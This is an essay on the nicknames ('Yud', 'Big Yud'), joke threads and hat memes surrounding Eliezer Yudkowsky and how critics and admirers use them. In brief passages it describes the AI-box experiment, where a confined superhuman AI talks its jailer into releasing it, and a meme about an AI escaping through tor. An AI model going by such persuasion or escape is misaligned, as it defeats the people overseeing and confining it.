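# "Yud", "Big Yud" and "Yudkowskian": the nicknames and memes around Eliezer Yudkowsky

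## Who is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and how did his own readers first joke about him?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for more than two decades that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He did not attend high school or college. TIME (2023) dates the nonprofit he founded, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to 2000, while LessWrong's biography page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists him as a co-founder and gives the year as 2001. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its researchers worked on how to make AI systems do what their makers want. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI.

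Yudkowsky won his readers with essays. In the late 2000s he wrote about a post a day for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Readers call these posts on probability, bias, physics and minds "the Sequences". *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk about the style of writing that followed, traces that style to the blog's comments section. The people who gathered there, on LessWrong and around related blogs are called the rationalists. Others found the group through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry tries to work out magic by the scientific method.

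He turned to the wider public late. TIME reported that on 1 April 2022 he announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new mission and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. In February 2023 he went on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and found that people listened. He then appeared on more podcasts, gave a TED talk and wrote an op-ed for TIME. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

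Two groups outside Yudkowsky's readership have shaped how people talk about him, and both call him "Yud". SneerClub is a forum for mocking rationalists, first on Reddit and later on awful.systems. E/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", is an online movement for building AI as fast as possible, and its members see Yudkowsky as an opponent. But his admirers wrote the oldest well-known jokes about him, which use his full name.

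### The "Facts"

On 22 March 2009, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong about people calling him a cult leader. The site was then about two and a half weeks old, if *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), is right that it opened around 5 March. Yudkowsky wrote that the charge used to scare him because he couldn't check that his readers agreed with him for good reasons. He had relaxed after seeing people on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, accuse its owner, the investor Paul Graham, of the same thing, even though Graham wasn't asking for donations or trying to save the world. By then he was irritated instead by readers who made a show of how free they were to disagree.

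About thirteen hours later, a user named steven0461 posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts* (2009), a list of twenty jokes, and invited readers to add more. The jokes were modeled on "Chuck Norris facts", deadpan claims about the action-film star's superhuman toughness that had been all over the internet since 2005. Some entries directly adapt Chuck Norris jokes. For example, a commenter changed the joke that Chuck Norris has no chin behind his beard, only another fist, to say that Yudkowsky has only another brain behind his. Readers have since left more than 300 comments, most of them further jokes.

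These jokes require more background reading than the originals. In one, Yudkowsky holds up a blank sheet of paper, says "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory", and so creates the universe. In the Sequences, the "map" is what a person believes and the "territory" is the world. If nobody knows how something works, the blank spot is on the map, and the thing itself isn't necessarily empty or inherently mysterious. Yudkowsky uses the distinction to separate beliefs from the world, but in the joke, stating the rule brings a world into existence to match it.

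A commenter named Liron contributed "Eliezer two-boxes on Newcomb's problem, and both boxes contain money." In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a predictor who is almost never wrong sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to take the opaque box alone. The player may take that box or both. Some people argue for taking both, since the money is already in place and the extra $1,000 is free. Others, including Yudkowsky, point out that "one-boxers" get $1 million while people who take both get $1,000. Nobody should ever get $1,001,000, because that would require taking both boxes after the predictor expected otherwise. In Liron's joke, Yudkowsky gets that amount by going against his own position. Other commenters went further, writing that he takes three boxes or that he "Omegas" on the problem,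 Omega being LessWrong's usual name for the predictor.

Another reader wrote, "Robert Aumann has proven that ideal Bayesians cannot disagree with Eliezer Yudkowsky." Aumann, an economist and mathematician, proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior probabilities, and who each know the other's current estimate (and know that the other knows it, and so on), must have the same estimate, even if they have seen different evidence. The theorem treats both people alike, but the joke implies that everyone else has to give way to Yudkowsky. Someone then repaired the logic by adding that ideal Bayesians can't disagree with him because they all *are* him.

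Even insiders missed some of the jokes. In one of steven0461's entries, Yudkowsky brings peace to the Middle East from inside a freight container, through a straw. A reader complained that it might as well be about Chuck Norris, and someone replied that it was an AI-box joke. Yudkowsky had claimed that locking up a superhuman AI wouldn't work because it would talk its way out, and he tested this by playing the AI in text conversations with a volunteer jailer. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the March 2021 version of an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki with a low opinion of him, criticises him for never releasing the transcripts.

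My favourite misfire would be hard to invent, and it belongs to the line "Eliezer Yudkowsky will never have a mid-life crisis."

One reader didn't get the joke, and another explained that Yudkowsky means to live forever, so his life would have no middle. (He is a transhumanist and signed up to have his body frozen at death.) A different reader guessed that the point was "AGI is coming soon", meaning AI at a human level or above. That wasn't the intended answer, but it fits Yudkowsky's public image since 2022 better.

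### Worship or teasing?

When people objected, steven0461 offered to add a disclaimer calling the list "mindless nerd amusement, not worship or mockery", or to take it down. Vaniver, who later helped revive LessWrong, worried mostly that having such a list on Yudkowsky's own site lent support to talk of a personality cult and an oversized ego, and thought a sensible host would say "very funny" and remove it within a day. Ilya Shpitser objected to the jokes themselves, calling them "pretty creepy" and comparing them to American tall tales about the giant lumberjack Paul Bunyan, which Shpitser thought serve a need for heroes more than a need for laughs. Richard Kennaway half agreed, calling the thread an elaborate castle of humour that would not exist without its foundation, "yay Eliezer Yudkowsky!"

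The list also came up in a separate argument in 2010, when a critic who posted as XiXiDu asked on LessWrong why anyone should believe the Singularity Institute's claims. Readers who thought the challenge badly written began comparing it with other bad posts, and one of them named the "Facts" as "the most embarrassing thing I've ever read on this site". But XiXiDu defended the jokes, arguing that outsiders who saw the community laughing at itself might conclude that it wasn't a cult.

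One commenter in that discussion thought that every joke boiled down to "Eliezer is brilliant" plus a display of the joker's own esoteric knowledge, and that this doesn't count as making fun of an authority figure. Most of the jokes fit that description, such as those in which Yudkowsky beats the predictor, wins the argument with God or talks his way out of the womb. But some do make fun of him or his fans. "Unless otherwise specified, Eliezer Yudkowsky knows everything that he isn't telling you" reads most naturally as a dig at a man who hinted at results and kept the transcripts to himself. Another contributor mocked the fans by describing his name as a "sacred mantra" that people can chant to impress their friends without applying any rationality in their lives. A third mocked his proposal that a superhuman AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer,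 joking that the answer would always be whatever Eliezer wants.

A long-time reader, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, suggested in 2010 that the two sides read the list differently because of when they had started reading Yudkowsky. The "old hands" had read him on Overcoming Bias, when he and Hanson were the only main writers. To them he already had very high status, and the list was a fun way to lower it a little. Newcomers arrived at a community site with many authors and didn't already see him that way. They thought the list was *giving* him high status, which struck them as unjustified and weird.

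This is a good explanation of how one text could look like two, and the date supports it, since nearly everyone on LessWrong in March 2009 had come over from the older blog. It explains less about who laughed. Old hands had their worries too. Carl Shulman, who had posted a piece titled "Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info" the day before the list appeared, laughed out loud at it and still advised against promoting it. Nor did newcomers stay away. The post had 47 votes at the time of the 2010 argument and a score of 245 by 2025, so most of its approval came from people who voted after the supposed culture clash. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rebuilt site gives more weight to the votes of established users.)

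Yudkowsky joined the same discussion, writing that most of the "facts" embarrassed him but that he still told the one about the blank map at parties. He has tended to be touchier about being given too little credit. In the comments under *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, a reader who had once thought him the smartest man on the planet wondered whether he had merely summed up other people's work. Yudkowsky estimated that about 15% of the Sequences was original, similar to an ordinary academic paper, and attributed the "merely summing up" view to people making a "Display of Independence" from him. He granted that anyone who had credited him with all of it was overexcited.

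A joke thread is poor evidence for or against a cult. Yudkowsky's behaviour towards the community is better evidence. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several interviewees said the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, but it also says Yudkowsky has little interest in running one and has consistently kept his distance from efforts to build the community.

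### The jokes travel

A commenter named ata posted a photograph in the thread of Yudkowsky giving a talk, with a doctored slide behind him. Yudkowsky later added a note "for the clueless (i.e. RationalWiki)" that it was "not an actual slide from any talk I have given". When pressed on the "i.e.", he answered that he had seen people mistake the slide for a real one only on RationalWiki.

The mistake was smaller than this makes it sound. David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor, went looking for it and found a colleague assuring others, from memory of the speech, that Yudkowsky had meant the slide as a joke. The colleague was right that it was a joke, but a fan had made it about Yudkowsky. The colleague, who also posted on LessWrong, soon apologised for an honest error and enjoyed having been called clueless by Eliezer. The same person had started RationalWiki's article on LessWrong in May 2010,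 when the site seemed to them "weird and unsettling rather than awesome".

RationalWiki's editors also quote the list in their article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Near the top is steven0461's line that the security expert Bruce Schneier, before going to sleep, "scans his computer for uploaded copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky". (In the Chuck Norris original, the bogeyman checks his closet for Norris. Programmers had already made a set of "facts" about Schneier, so the joke ranks Yudkowsky above another nerd hero.) Further down, the editors cite the whole list as a sign that LessWrong "may have developed a little eeny weeny tiny bit of a personality cult". The joke's wording is unchanged, but LessWrong's readers knew that nobody believed it. In an article that goes on to say he has almost no accomplishments, it looks like a sample of what his followers think. The editors use much the same style themselves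 when they remark that Plato, Aristotle and Kant "just weren't as smart as Yudkowsky believes himself to be", which is close to a Yudkowsky fact but mocks him instead of praising him.

Alexander, by contrast, stayed fond of the list. In 2014 he wrote that the time before the "Facts" "must have been very sad to live in". He made the other joke of this kind that stuck in his 2016 essay *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*. The essay opens with the split between Sunni and Shia Muslims, which began as a dispute over who was the rightful caliph, or successor to Muhammad, and has lasted fourteen centuries. Alexander argues that such groups aren't really about their founding dispute. People who are already alike in some way gather around a "rallying flag" and then develop their own culture, with in-jokes, villains and exaggerated stories about the founders.

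Then he turns to the rationalists and says he has long been bothered by the question of what they all believe. After much thought, he reports, he has a clear answer: "rationalism is the belief that Eliezer Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph." He immediately takes it back ("No! Sorry!") and says that they have no shared creed. In his account, the Sequences were the flag, and "Do you like Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog?" turned out to be a handy way of finding people who thought alike. A few paragraphs later he starts to make the caliph joke again and breaks off.

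The line depends on that retraction but has sometimes been quoted without it. On the old LessWrong wiki, an editor found it quoted in an account of the community without the apology and objected, fairly, that this was a joke "taken out of its context". Still, the joke is closer to Alexander's considered view than the "Facts" are to anyone's. He did think that a taste for Yudkowsky's writing had brought these people together, and denied only that they owed Yudkowsky any allegiance.

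## Who says "Yud" and "Big Yud", and in what tone?

"Yud" is the first syllable of Yudkowsky's surname and rhymes with "would". Both people who despise him and people who think he is right about AI use it, so the tone depends on the speaker. "Big Yud" is less neutral. "Big" before a name can mark someone as the boss or the star, or mock them for acting like one, and hardly anyone seems to say "Big Yud" entirely seriously.

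The early LessWrong jokes relied on the name being long. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, a commenter named avalot wrote that the name "can't be abbreviated. It must take up most of your tweet." Another reader asked whether the jokes would be less funny with only his first name. Someone replied that Chuck Norris jokes always use the full name, but that "Yudkowsky" alone has the same rhythm as "Chuck Norris". Someone else brought up the letter k, which is supposed to be funny. When these readers weren't joking, they shortened the name to "Eliezer" or "EY".

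### The forum named after his complaint

Nobody seems to have recorded who first said "Yud". The oldest examples that can be dated even roughly come from SneerClub, which almost certainly got its name from Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky had been trying to explain why the members of Dark Lord Potter, a forum for Harry Potter fan fiction, disliked his story. He blamed "a standard Internet phenomenon" that he called a Sneer Club, a group of people who enjoy picking on a chosen target and congratulating each other on their hits. In his view, such a club attracts bullies even if it is right about its target. He believed that God doesn't exist, but that a club for sneering at religious people would still attract bullies. His best guess was that RationalWiki had started out sneering at homeopathy, and that its editors had then decided they were clever enough to take on everything else, including quantum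 mechanics. He thought Dark Lord Potter's members saw themselves as an elite, and that an outsider's well-reviewed story had threatened their status.

Some of his critics then started SneerClub and put these remarks in its sidebar. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* reproduces them and introduces them as a "'Big Yud' comment". The wiki's editor stops short of saying that the forum took its name from the comment, but it is hard to see where else the name would have come from. The editor also put "Big Yud" in inverted commas, which suggests a word borrowed from the forum. The founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy, a forum for making fun of bad philosophy, where a notice advertised SneerClub as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". (The wiki itself gives 2016 as the starting date.)

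Yudkowsky wrote his description of bullies with other people in mind, but his critics adopted it for themselves. They enjoy it when outsiders don't get the joke. In one thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a baffled newcomer asked for a plain description of the forum in the sidebar. "But that is no fun," a regular replied, adding that working out the sidebar was a rite of passage. Another member offered the description "we are jocks who beat up nerds", and someone explained that this was also an in-joke, since rationalists tend to see their critics that way and most of SneerClub's members are nerds themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Not the critic who counts*, took the forum's name more literally. He described it as "devoted to sneering" and listed Yudkowsky among its typical targets.

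The oldest "Big Yud" found so far is in another thread from the *r/SneerClub archives*, where someone asks how the forum began. The archived copy has no date, but a member recalls Yudkowsky being a regular subject on other mocking forums "a couple years ago", before SneerClub existed, which would put the thread at around 2018. A former psychology student writes there that LessWrong seemed interesting at first, until it became annoying how often "Big Yud simply recycled a concept poorly" and then renamed it as if he had discovered something. "Big" suits the complaint that Yudkowsky makes himself look bigger than he is. A few sentences later the student drops the "Big" and recommends the "run-ins Yud had with Massimo Pigliucci", a philosopher, to anyone who wants to see "a guy clearly out of his element".

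Another person in the thread thought the forum had begun as a way to make fun of "Big Yud's cult". Someone else mentioned people who had "always been skeptical of the Yudkowsky cult". The accusation is the same in both comments, and I think the nickname makes it funnier without making it much more hostile.

The nickname became less of a joke as people kept using it. In 2025 CinnasVerses, a SneerClub regular, began a post by remarking that an opposition between altruism and selfishness "seems important to Yud", then quoted "23-year-old Yud" as a biographer might. The contempt comes only after that, when CinnasVerses writes that dreams of manipulating people run through his community "like mould spores in a condemned building".

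In early 2026 CinnasVerses joked about Yudkowsky's vanity, saying that "Yud made them list him" under both his essays and his later fiction at a rationalist event. Another member, Architeuthis, wrote that rationalists had invented their decision theory to prop up stories about godlike AIs, "Yud posing as a decision theory trailblazer notwithstanding". Yudkowsky published his own decision theory in 2010, so this is a real criticism of his work, but the criticism is in the word "posing" and would be no milder with his surname.

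### People who agree with him say it too

In May 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Russ Roberts's economics podcast, EconTalk. A listener reviewed the episode on The Motte, a discussion forum that grew out of the readership of Scott Alexander's blog. "I say this as someone who's mostly convinced of Big Yud's doomerism," the review begins. "Good lord, what a train wreck of a conversation." Doomerism is the belief that AI may well destroy humanity. When Roberts asked why AI would kill everyone, he was told to explain why it wouldn't, so that Yudkowsky could rebut his explanation.

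This writer, who sounds like an exasperated supporter, uses three names for Yudkowsky in one comment. The writer misspells his name as "Yudkowski" when describing what happened, and uses "Big Yud" only when admitting to agreeing with him, where the silly name makes the admission less earnest. The writer then uses "EY" for the practical advice, which is to prepare a five-minute explanation without jargon and try it out on people who have never read the Sequences.

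The replies in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023) vary. One person wondered, half joking, whether an evil AI might promote a terrible communicator to discredit its opponents. Another asked if anyone had proved that "Yud isn't a robotic exoskeleton" sent back from 2095. A third contrasted "Yuddites", a pun on the machine-smashing Luddites, with "any normal person".

But somebody also used "Yuddism" as the name of a hypothesis, and seriously tried to test it against the lack of visible aliens. The only mockery is a "(sigh)" just before the word "Yudkowsky". If Yudkowsky is right, almost any civilisation ends up building an AI that takes over everything within its reach. The writer first thought that humanity's survival so far must count against this, unless civilisations are very rare. Then it occurred to them that in such a universe only early civilisations, in regions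 nobody else had reached, would be around to wonder about it. On that reasoning, evidence that civilisations ought to be common would count *for* Yuddism, though the writer suspected a mistake somewhere.

On LessWrong that year, people were arguing about whether Yudkowsky should tone himself down for the public. One commenter thought he shouldn't, because journalists such as Ezra Klein were already making his position more palatable and it was good to have somebody "just speaking honestly", even from the far pessimistic end. The commenter calls him "Eliezer" until the last line, "let Yud speak his truth". "Speak your truth" is self-help language, and using it with "Yud" makes the line affectionate teasing from someone on his side.

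Another LessWrong commenter went the other way. Rereading an old Facebook post of Yudkowsky's, they recognised it as roughly when their attitude began to shift from "Yudkowsky is a genius" to "lol, what's Big Yud catastrophizing about today?" Here the change of name does accompany a loss of respect. But the commenter was reconstructing the shift in hindsight, and warned that people always tidy up such stories. Both phrases summarise a mood, so they don't show that the commenter ever switched names in ordinary conversation.

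More recently, "Yud" has also served as plain shorthand. In 2025, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the magazine The Argument led to a long debate in the comments. A sceptic wanted solid evidence that anyone was about to build a superhuman AI. A defender of the book answered that recent progress in mathematics, along with chatbots that encourage people's delusions, was "weak evidence in favor of Yud's thesis", but added, "None of this proves that Yud is right, of course", since both sides were relying on theory. The defender used the nickname without evident affection or mockery. In 2026, a LessWrong user had the AI model Claude check the facts in a YouTube debate, and Claude listed one speaker as "Eliezer Yudkowsky ('Yud')", as if it were an ordinary short name for him.

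Another commenter on the review, who had read Yudkowsky for almost twenty years, planned to share it with friends who would find "straight Yud offputting". Yudkowsky himself seems happy with the nickname, since his main X profile points readers to a second account called @allTheYud. He has made no known public statement about the nickname, so the handle is the best evidence of his attitude. He may have chosen it to reclaim an insult or just to save characters, but he is unlikely to have chosen it if he hated the name.

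### "Eliezer", "Yudkowsky" and "EY"

Someone who says "Yud" has probably read a good deal by or about Yudkowsky and doesn't feel obliged to be polite. The other names suggest different kinds of distance, though none of them reliably shows whether the speaker likes him.

Insiders call him "Eliezer". Kelsey Piper, who wrote the review in The Argument, used the name in the comments when she wrote that "one thing I think Eliezer believes that I do not" is that superhuman AI will soon need very little computing power. People on LessWrong normally use first names, even when they are arguing. In the same discussion as the "lol" comment, somebody described what "Eliezer said in the TIME article" as "entirely deranged". In that op-ed, he wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a ban on building advanced AI.

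People use "Yudkowsky" when making a case to strangers, including in some of the harshest attacks on him. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say that the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They call him "Yudkowsky", and use "Y&S" for him and Soares, as if citing a textbook. A SneerClub member with a background in computer science wrote of "disgust for Yudkowsky and his ilk". A former fan on the Effective Altruism Forum also stuck to the surname in an attack, but later decided the post was needlessly hostile and toned it down.

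The surname is just as common in praise. When a reader of The Motte asked in January 2026 what everyone thought of him, the answers in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for January 4, 2026* (2026) ranged from "Earth's greatest living philosopher" to the view that he hadn't even been the best thinker on LessWrong. One person answered by counting the LessWrong quotations they had saved over the years, and found eighteen by Yudkowsky and ten by Alexander. The same person wondered whether Yudkowsky had defeated himself, because the people building the AI he fears often say that his writings inspired them. Nobody in this exchange called him "Yud", though others on the forum had been calling him "Big Yud" less than three years before. The question was about his place in history, and people seem to use the nickname when reacting to something he has just done.

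"EY" is the most businesslike of the four, but it can be just as unfriendly. The person who wrote the harshest reply to the EconTalk review called him "EY" and thought the whole thing was "a grift" to attract rich donors. Readers also need to know who he is already to understand the initials. Another person in that thread had "no idea who EY is" but thought he might be a conspiracy theorist who used to post on a martial arts forum, and admitted that nothing linked the two "aside from the EY thing". Several people corrected the mistake.

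## How did the fedora become part of his public image, and does it matter?

A fedora is a soft felt hat with a brim and a creased crown. Know Your Meme's *Fedora Shaming* traces the name to Victorien Sardou's play *Fédora*, in which Sarah Bernhardt wore one. Women wore the hat first, then men, and later generations associated it with the gangsters of the 1920s. In the late 2000s young men started wearing it again as vintage fashion, and people online began laughing at them almost immediately.

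In January 2008 a contributor to Urban Dictionary, where anyone can define slang, defined the fedora by its wearer, a "loser who is desperately seeking for a style to call their own". By October 2012 the definition had 109 votes for it and 119 against. By then there was also a Facebook page called "Take that Fedora off, you look like a tool", and several blogs were devoted to photographs of people wearing fedoras. One of them, "Fedoras of OKC", took its pictures from the dating site OkCupid. A popular Reddit post mocked wearers who wrongly think they look like Humphrey Bogart by putting him, in a suit and fedora, next to a young man who had paired the hat with a pullover.

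The fedora eventually came to stand for a type of person. Know Your Meme connects it with the "neckbeard", an unkempt and often misogynistic internet user, and with the "nice guy" who expects romance in return for good manners. People also type "*tips fedora*" under an opinion to suggest that its author is the sort of young man who would wear one. They can use it to dismiss an argument without answering it, which makes it handy against Yudkowsky. He was close to the stereotype even without the hat, since he is self-taught and wrote a million words on how to think, then a Harry Potter novel on the same subject.

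### The spring of 2023

Most people had never seen Yudkowsky until 2023. His episode of the Bankless podcast came out in February, and TIME published his op-ed on 29 March. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, now lists the op-ed as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". The letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce the most capable models, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the biggest computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear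 powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the op-ed at a White House press briefing, according to TIME. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film about astronomers who can't get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. Other readers there were excited that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

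The same readers argued about the airstrike. Some thought Yudkowsky was merely describing a treaty backed by force. A critic answered that the target might be a country that had never signed the treaty. A defender thought a country flagrantly ignoring the Biological Weapons Convention could also expect an eventual military response, whether or not it had signed. Another critic granted that the plan made sense for somebody who put the chance of doom above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Someone replied that even a 15% chance of extinction ought to frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Much of the argument over the op-ed was therefore about the probability of doom, a separate question from whether states may enforce a treaty by force.

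Yudkowsky defended himself to the host after his TED talk in April. He said that all international agreements ultimately rest on force, and that he had never proposed that individuals "run out and use violence", which he thought wouldn't work anyway.

The long video interviews began around the same time. Lex Fridman, who has one of the largest audiences in podcasting, talked to him for almost three and a half hours. Dwarkesh Patel released an interview of just over four hours on 6 April. In the description, Patel says he spent the time trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky explained why Patel was wrong.

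The fedora is associated with these interviews, though written accounts of it are surprisingly scarce. The clearest comes from a detractor, who later recalled that Yudkowsky "wore a fedora and started talking about 4chan greentexts in his first major interview". (Greentexts are very short stories in a format from 4chan, an anonymous message board.) The "first major interview" could be Bankless but is more likely Fridman's, which reached many more people.

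Yudkowsky's supporters had plenty of complaints that spring, but none about his clothes. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, LessWrong's discussion of the Fridman interview, readers worried that he assumed too much background knowledge. He had asked Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking human shut in a box by slow, stupid aliens. Fridman kept straying from the scenario and Yudkowsky kept returning to it, an exchange one listener found "pretty painful". Another pointed out that people who don't understand a thought experiment are often just bored by it.

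The TED talk got a rougher reception. In *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a reader who credited him with bringing them into the field called it "terrible" and said he should improve quickly or step aside. Another reader pointed to the standing ovation and argued that the audience saw a scientist warning of a disaster with no obvious interest in looking good, which a smoother speaker would have had to fake. The first reader partly changed their mind, deciding that condescension was what put people off and that this talk had less of it than usual.

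*Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* contains a similar complaint about the EconTalk interview. Its writer thought Yudkowsky had done much better with Patel, who knew the subject and asked better questions. The people most anxious about Yudkowsky's image in 2023 hadn't noticed the hat putting listeners off.

### Did the op-ed start a wave of memes?

Know Your Meme's entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* went up on 22 March 2023, a week before the op-ed, so the op-ed doesn't explain how he became a meme. The entry was still an unconfirmed submission when an editor last updated it in February 2025. Its text doesn't mention a fedora.

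The meme it does describe is much older than the op-ed. In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford called "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start", and MIRI put the recording on YouTube that December. An hour and eleven minutes in, he says "aaahh!", makes a frightened face and waves his hands beside his head. Fans used a still of this as a reaction image, a picture posted in place of a reply to show a feeling.

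The earliest dated example in the entry is a tweet of 22 November 2022, whose author called the picture "yudkowsky_screaming.jpg". Six days later someone else posted it with the caption "Mfw the shrimp start downloading the Diplomacy weights through Starlink through tor" ("mfw" means "my face when"). Meta had just announced Cicero, an AI that could play the negotiating game Diplomacy, so the "weights" are presumably the numbers that make up that trained model. The absurd details add up to something like a very online person's nightmare about AI escaping. In about four months the first tweet got some 290 likes and the second about 40. These small numbers fit an in-joke among people who already knew who the screaming man was, most of whom probably shared some of his alarm.

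The op-ed did supply a phrase. People who remember only one thing about it remember the airstrike, and they tend to forget the treaty that was supposed to come first. One angry reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was soon arguing against "repeatedly bombing China". Yudkowsky hadn't suggested that, although his rule would cover any country that stayed outside the agreement.

Jokes about the hat are harder to find and even harder to date. The New York Times once included Yudkowsky in a list of important people in modern AI, with a photograph of him in a conspicuous hat and odd glasses. Some people who were mocking e/acc's founder, apparently in December 2023, also mocked the picture. "You may not like it, but this is what peak rationality looks like," one wrote, adapting a stock caption for unflattering photographs. Another said that the hat could only work with New Year's Eve glasses from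 a year with "00" in it. In an undated joke thread on The Motte, someone accuses Yudkowsky of wasting twenty years of the AI safety movement's goodwill "in a single tweet", and others discuss what kind of man likes a brimmed hat.

That is weak evidence for a wave of pictures. Many may have circulated on Twitter without anyone recording them, but only a handful of jokes survive, mostly from people who already thought he was ridiculous.

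### The golden top hat

By 2025 people associated Yudkowsky with a golden top hat rather than a fedora. Kevin Roose's New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), came out just before Yudkowsky's book. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*. Roose writes that for the book tour Yudkowsky trimmed a beard of "rabbinical length" and replaced "his signature golden top hat with a muted newsboy cap". Yudkowsky drily told him that the cap was "a result of observer feedback". He had also taken one of his self-published novels off Amazon after a fan warned that its erotic content might put off new readers.

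A golden top hat doesn't fit the fedora stereotype of a man who doesn't know he looks silly, because nobody wears one without realizing how it looks. Critics who still associate Yudkowsky with the fedora are applying the older stereotype to someone who is at least partly in on the joke.

Yudkowsky's readers certainly treat his hat as part of his public image. *The Hats of LessOnline* (2026) is a mock-scientific report from LessOnline, a conference for LessWrong's readers and writers, where people spent the weekend stealing golden hats from each other. Someone had supplied decoys labelled "Eliezer's Hat" on the outside and "Decoy" on the inside. The author's girlfriend ended the second day with four hats, which the author examined in Aumann Hall, presumably named after the economist in an old joke about disagreeing with Yudkowsky. Specimens 1A and 1B come from batch U8510 of a costume company's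 adult-sized golden top hats. "Hat A" has no label and is supposedly the one Yudkowsky arrived in. The author could neither confirm nor rule out rumours of a "Hat B", possibly stolen from him at an earlier conference.

Like the "Facts" of 2009, it is humour that applies a great deal of learning to something trivial about Yudkowsky. Most of the relics are labelled as fakes and the aim of the game is to steal them, though a stranger could mistake it for veneration.

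### "Please Be Serious"

The argument about his clothes became most heated in 2026, after he appeared on Doom Debates, a YouTube show. Its host, Liron Shapira, is apparently the same Liron who wrote the joke about Newcomb's problem. An anonymous man who said he directed an AI lab had offered Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate him. The man interrupted, shouted and swore. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit, in the style of Victorian science fiction, with a hat and goggles.

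*Please Be Serious*, a post on LessWrong, asks Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances altogether. Its author thanks him for his work and wants him to keep writing, but argues that respectable people protect their reputations by choosing carefully whom they debate, and that Yudkowsky keeps damaging his. The author thinks a famous professor might get away with the goggles, but Yudkowsky has no degree and, in the author's opinion, not much charisma, so he can't get away with looking like "a cartoon villain" as well.

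Effective altruists have long advised each other to think of "weirdness points", a limited amount of oddity that each person can show before others stop listening. Someone who spends these points on clothes has fewer left for the cause. Gwern, in *Weirdness Points*, similarly argues that the stranger and more frightening the content of a piece of writing, the more standard and dry its form should be. Prestige can earn a person extra points, and Gwern's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who benefited enormously from his connection with Oxford. If the idea also applies to hats, a man who says that everyone is going to die should dress conventionally.

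Many replies on LessWrong rejected it. One reader thought it felt authoritarian to tell people how to dress. Another agreed that Yudkowsky should dress normally to meet the president, but not for an "unimportant, unserious debate" that had about 17,000 views. The same reader thought it would be sad to give up cool clothes while over forty, tired and expecting the world to end. A third guessed that the public is sick of polished professionals and might prefer someone who plainly isn't one, but admitted that this was "an empirical question and I have no proof". The author, who comes from Florida, answered that people there wouldn't mind casual clothes but would find this outfit distracting.

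The most developed reply came from someone with "no love for Yudkowsky", who compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement. That movement had conventional spokespeople at the same time, and they won over people who trust someone in a suit. Stallman gave the oddballs "a place to sink their teeth into", and Yudkowsky's oddballs have been unusually good at spreading his ideas. The author wasn't impressed, and asked whether AI safety needed a separate appeal to steampunk enthusiasts. The joke misses the point a little, since the reply was about people who distrust conventional spokespeople. A better objection is that having both kinds of spokesperson only works if the public can tell them apart. Newspapers choose their own photographs, and an editor who wants the movement to look silly will use one of Yudkowsky in his fedora.

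Readers of a critical essay about the debate, published on the Substack blog defenderofthebasic, were also divided. Some thought Yudkowsky's opponent was the less serious of the two, because he came with a stock of nicknames but knew hardly anything about Yudkowsky's published positions. One of them called Yudkowsky's costume a "cult-repelling outfit", reasoning that it is hard to worship a man in novelty glasses.

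The only numbers in the dispute come from a poll on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. It asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 respondents, about 53%, said no. A defender thought winning over nearly half was a good result for a man with such an alarming message. The reply from *Please Be Serious* was that one can take a speaker seriously without agreeing, and that the poll was the best evidence available of how he comes across to a general audience.

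The poll is very weak evidence. The respondents were Reddit users who chose to follow Harris and to vote, so they don't represent the general public. They weren't asked about his clothes. The author says the poll also came before much of the press scrutiny, and it gives no figure for any other spokesperson for comparison. Measuring the hat's effect would require showing two randomly chosen groups the same talk, with the hat for one and without it for the other, and asking both the same questions, which nobody in the argument had done.

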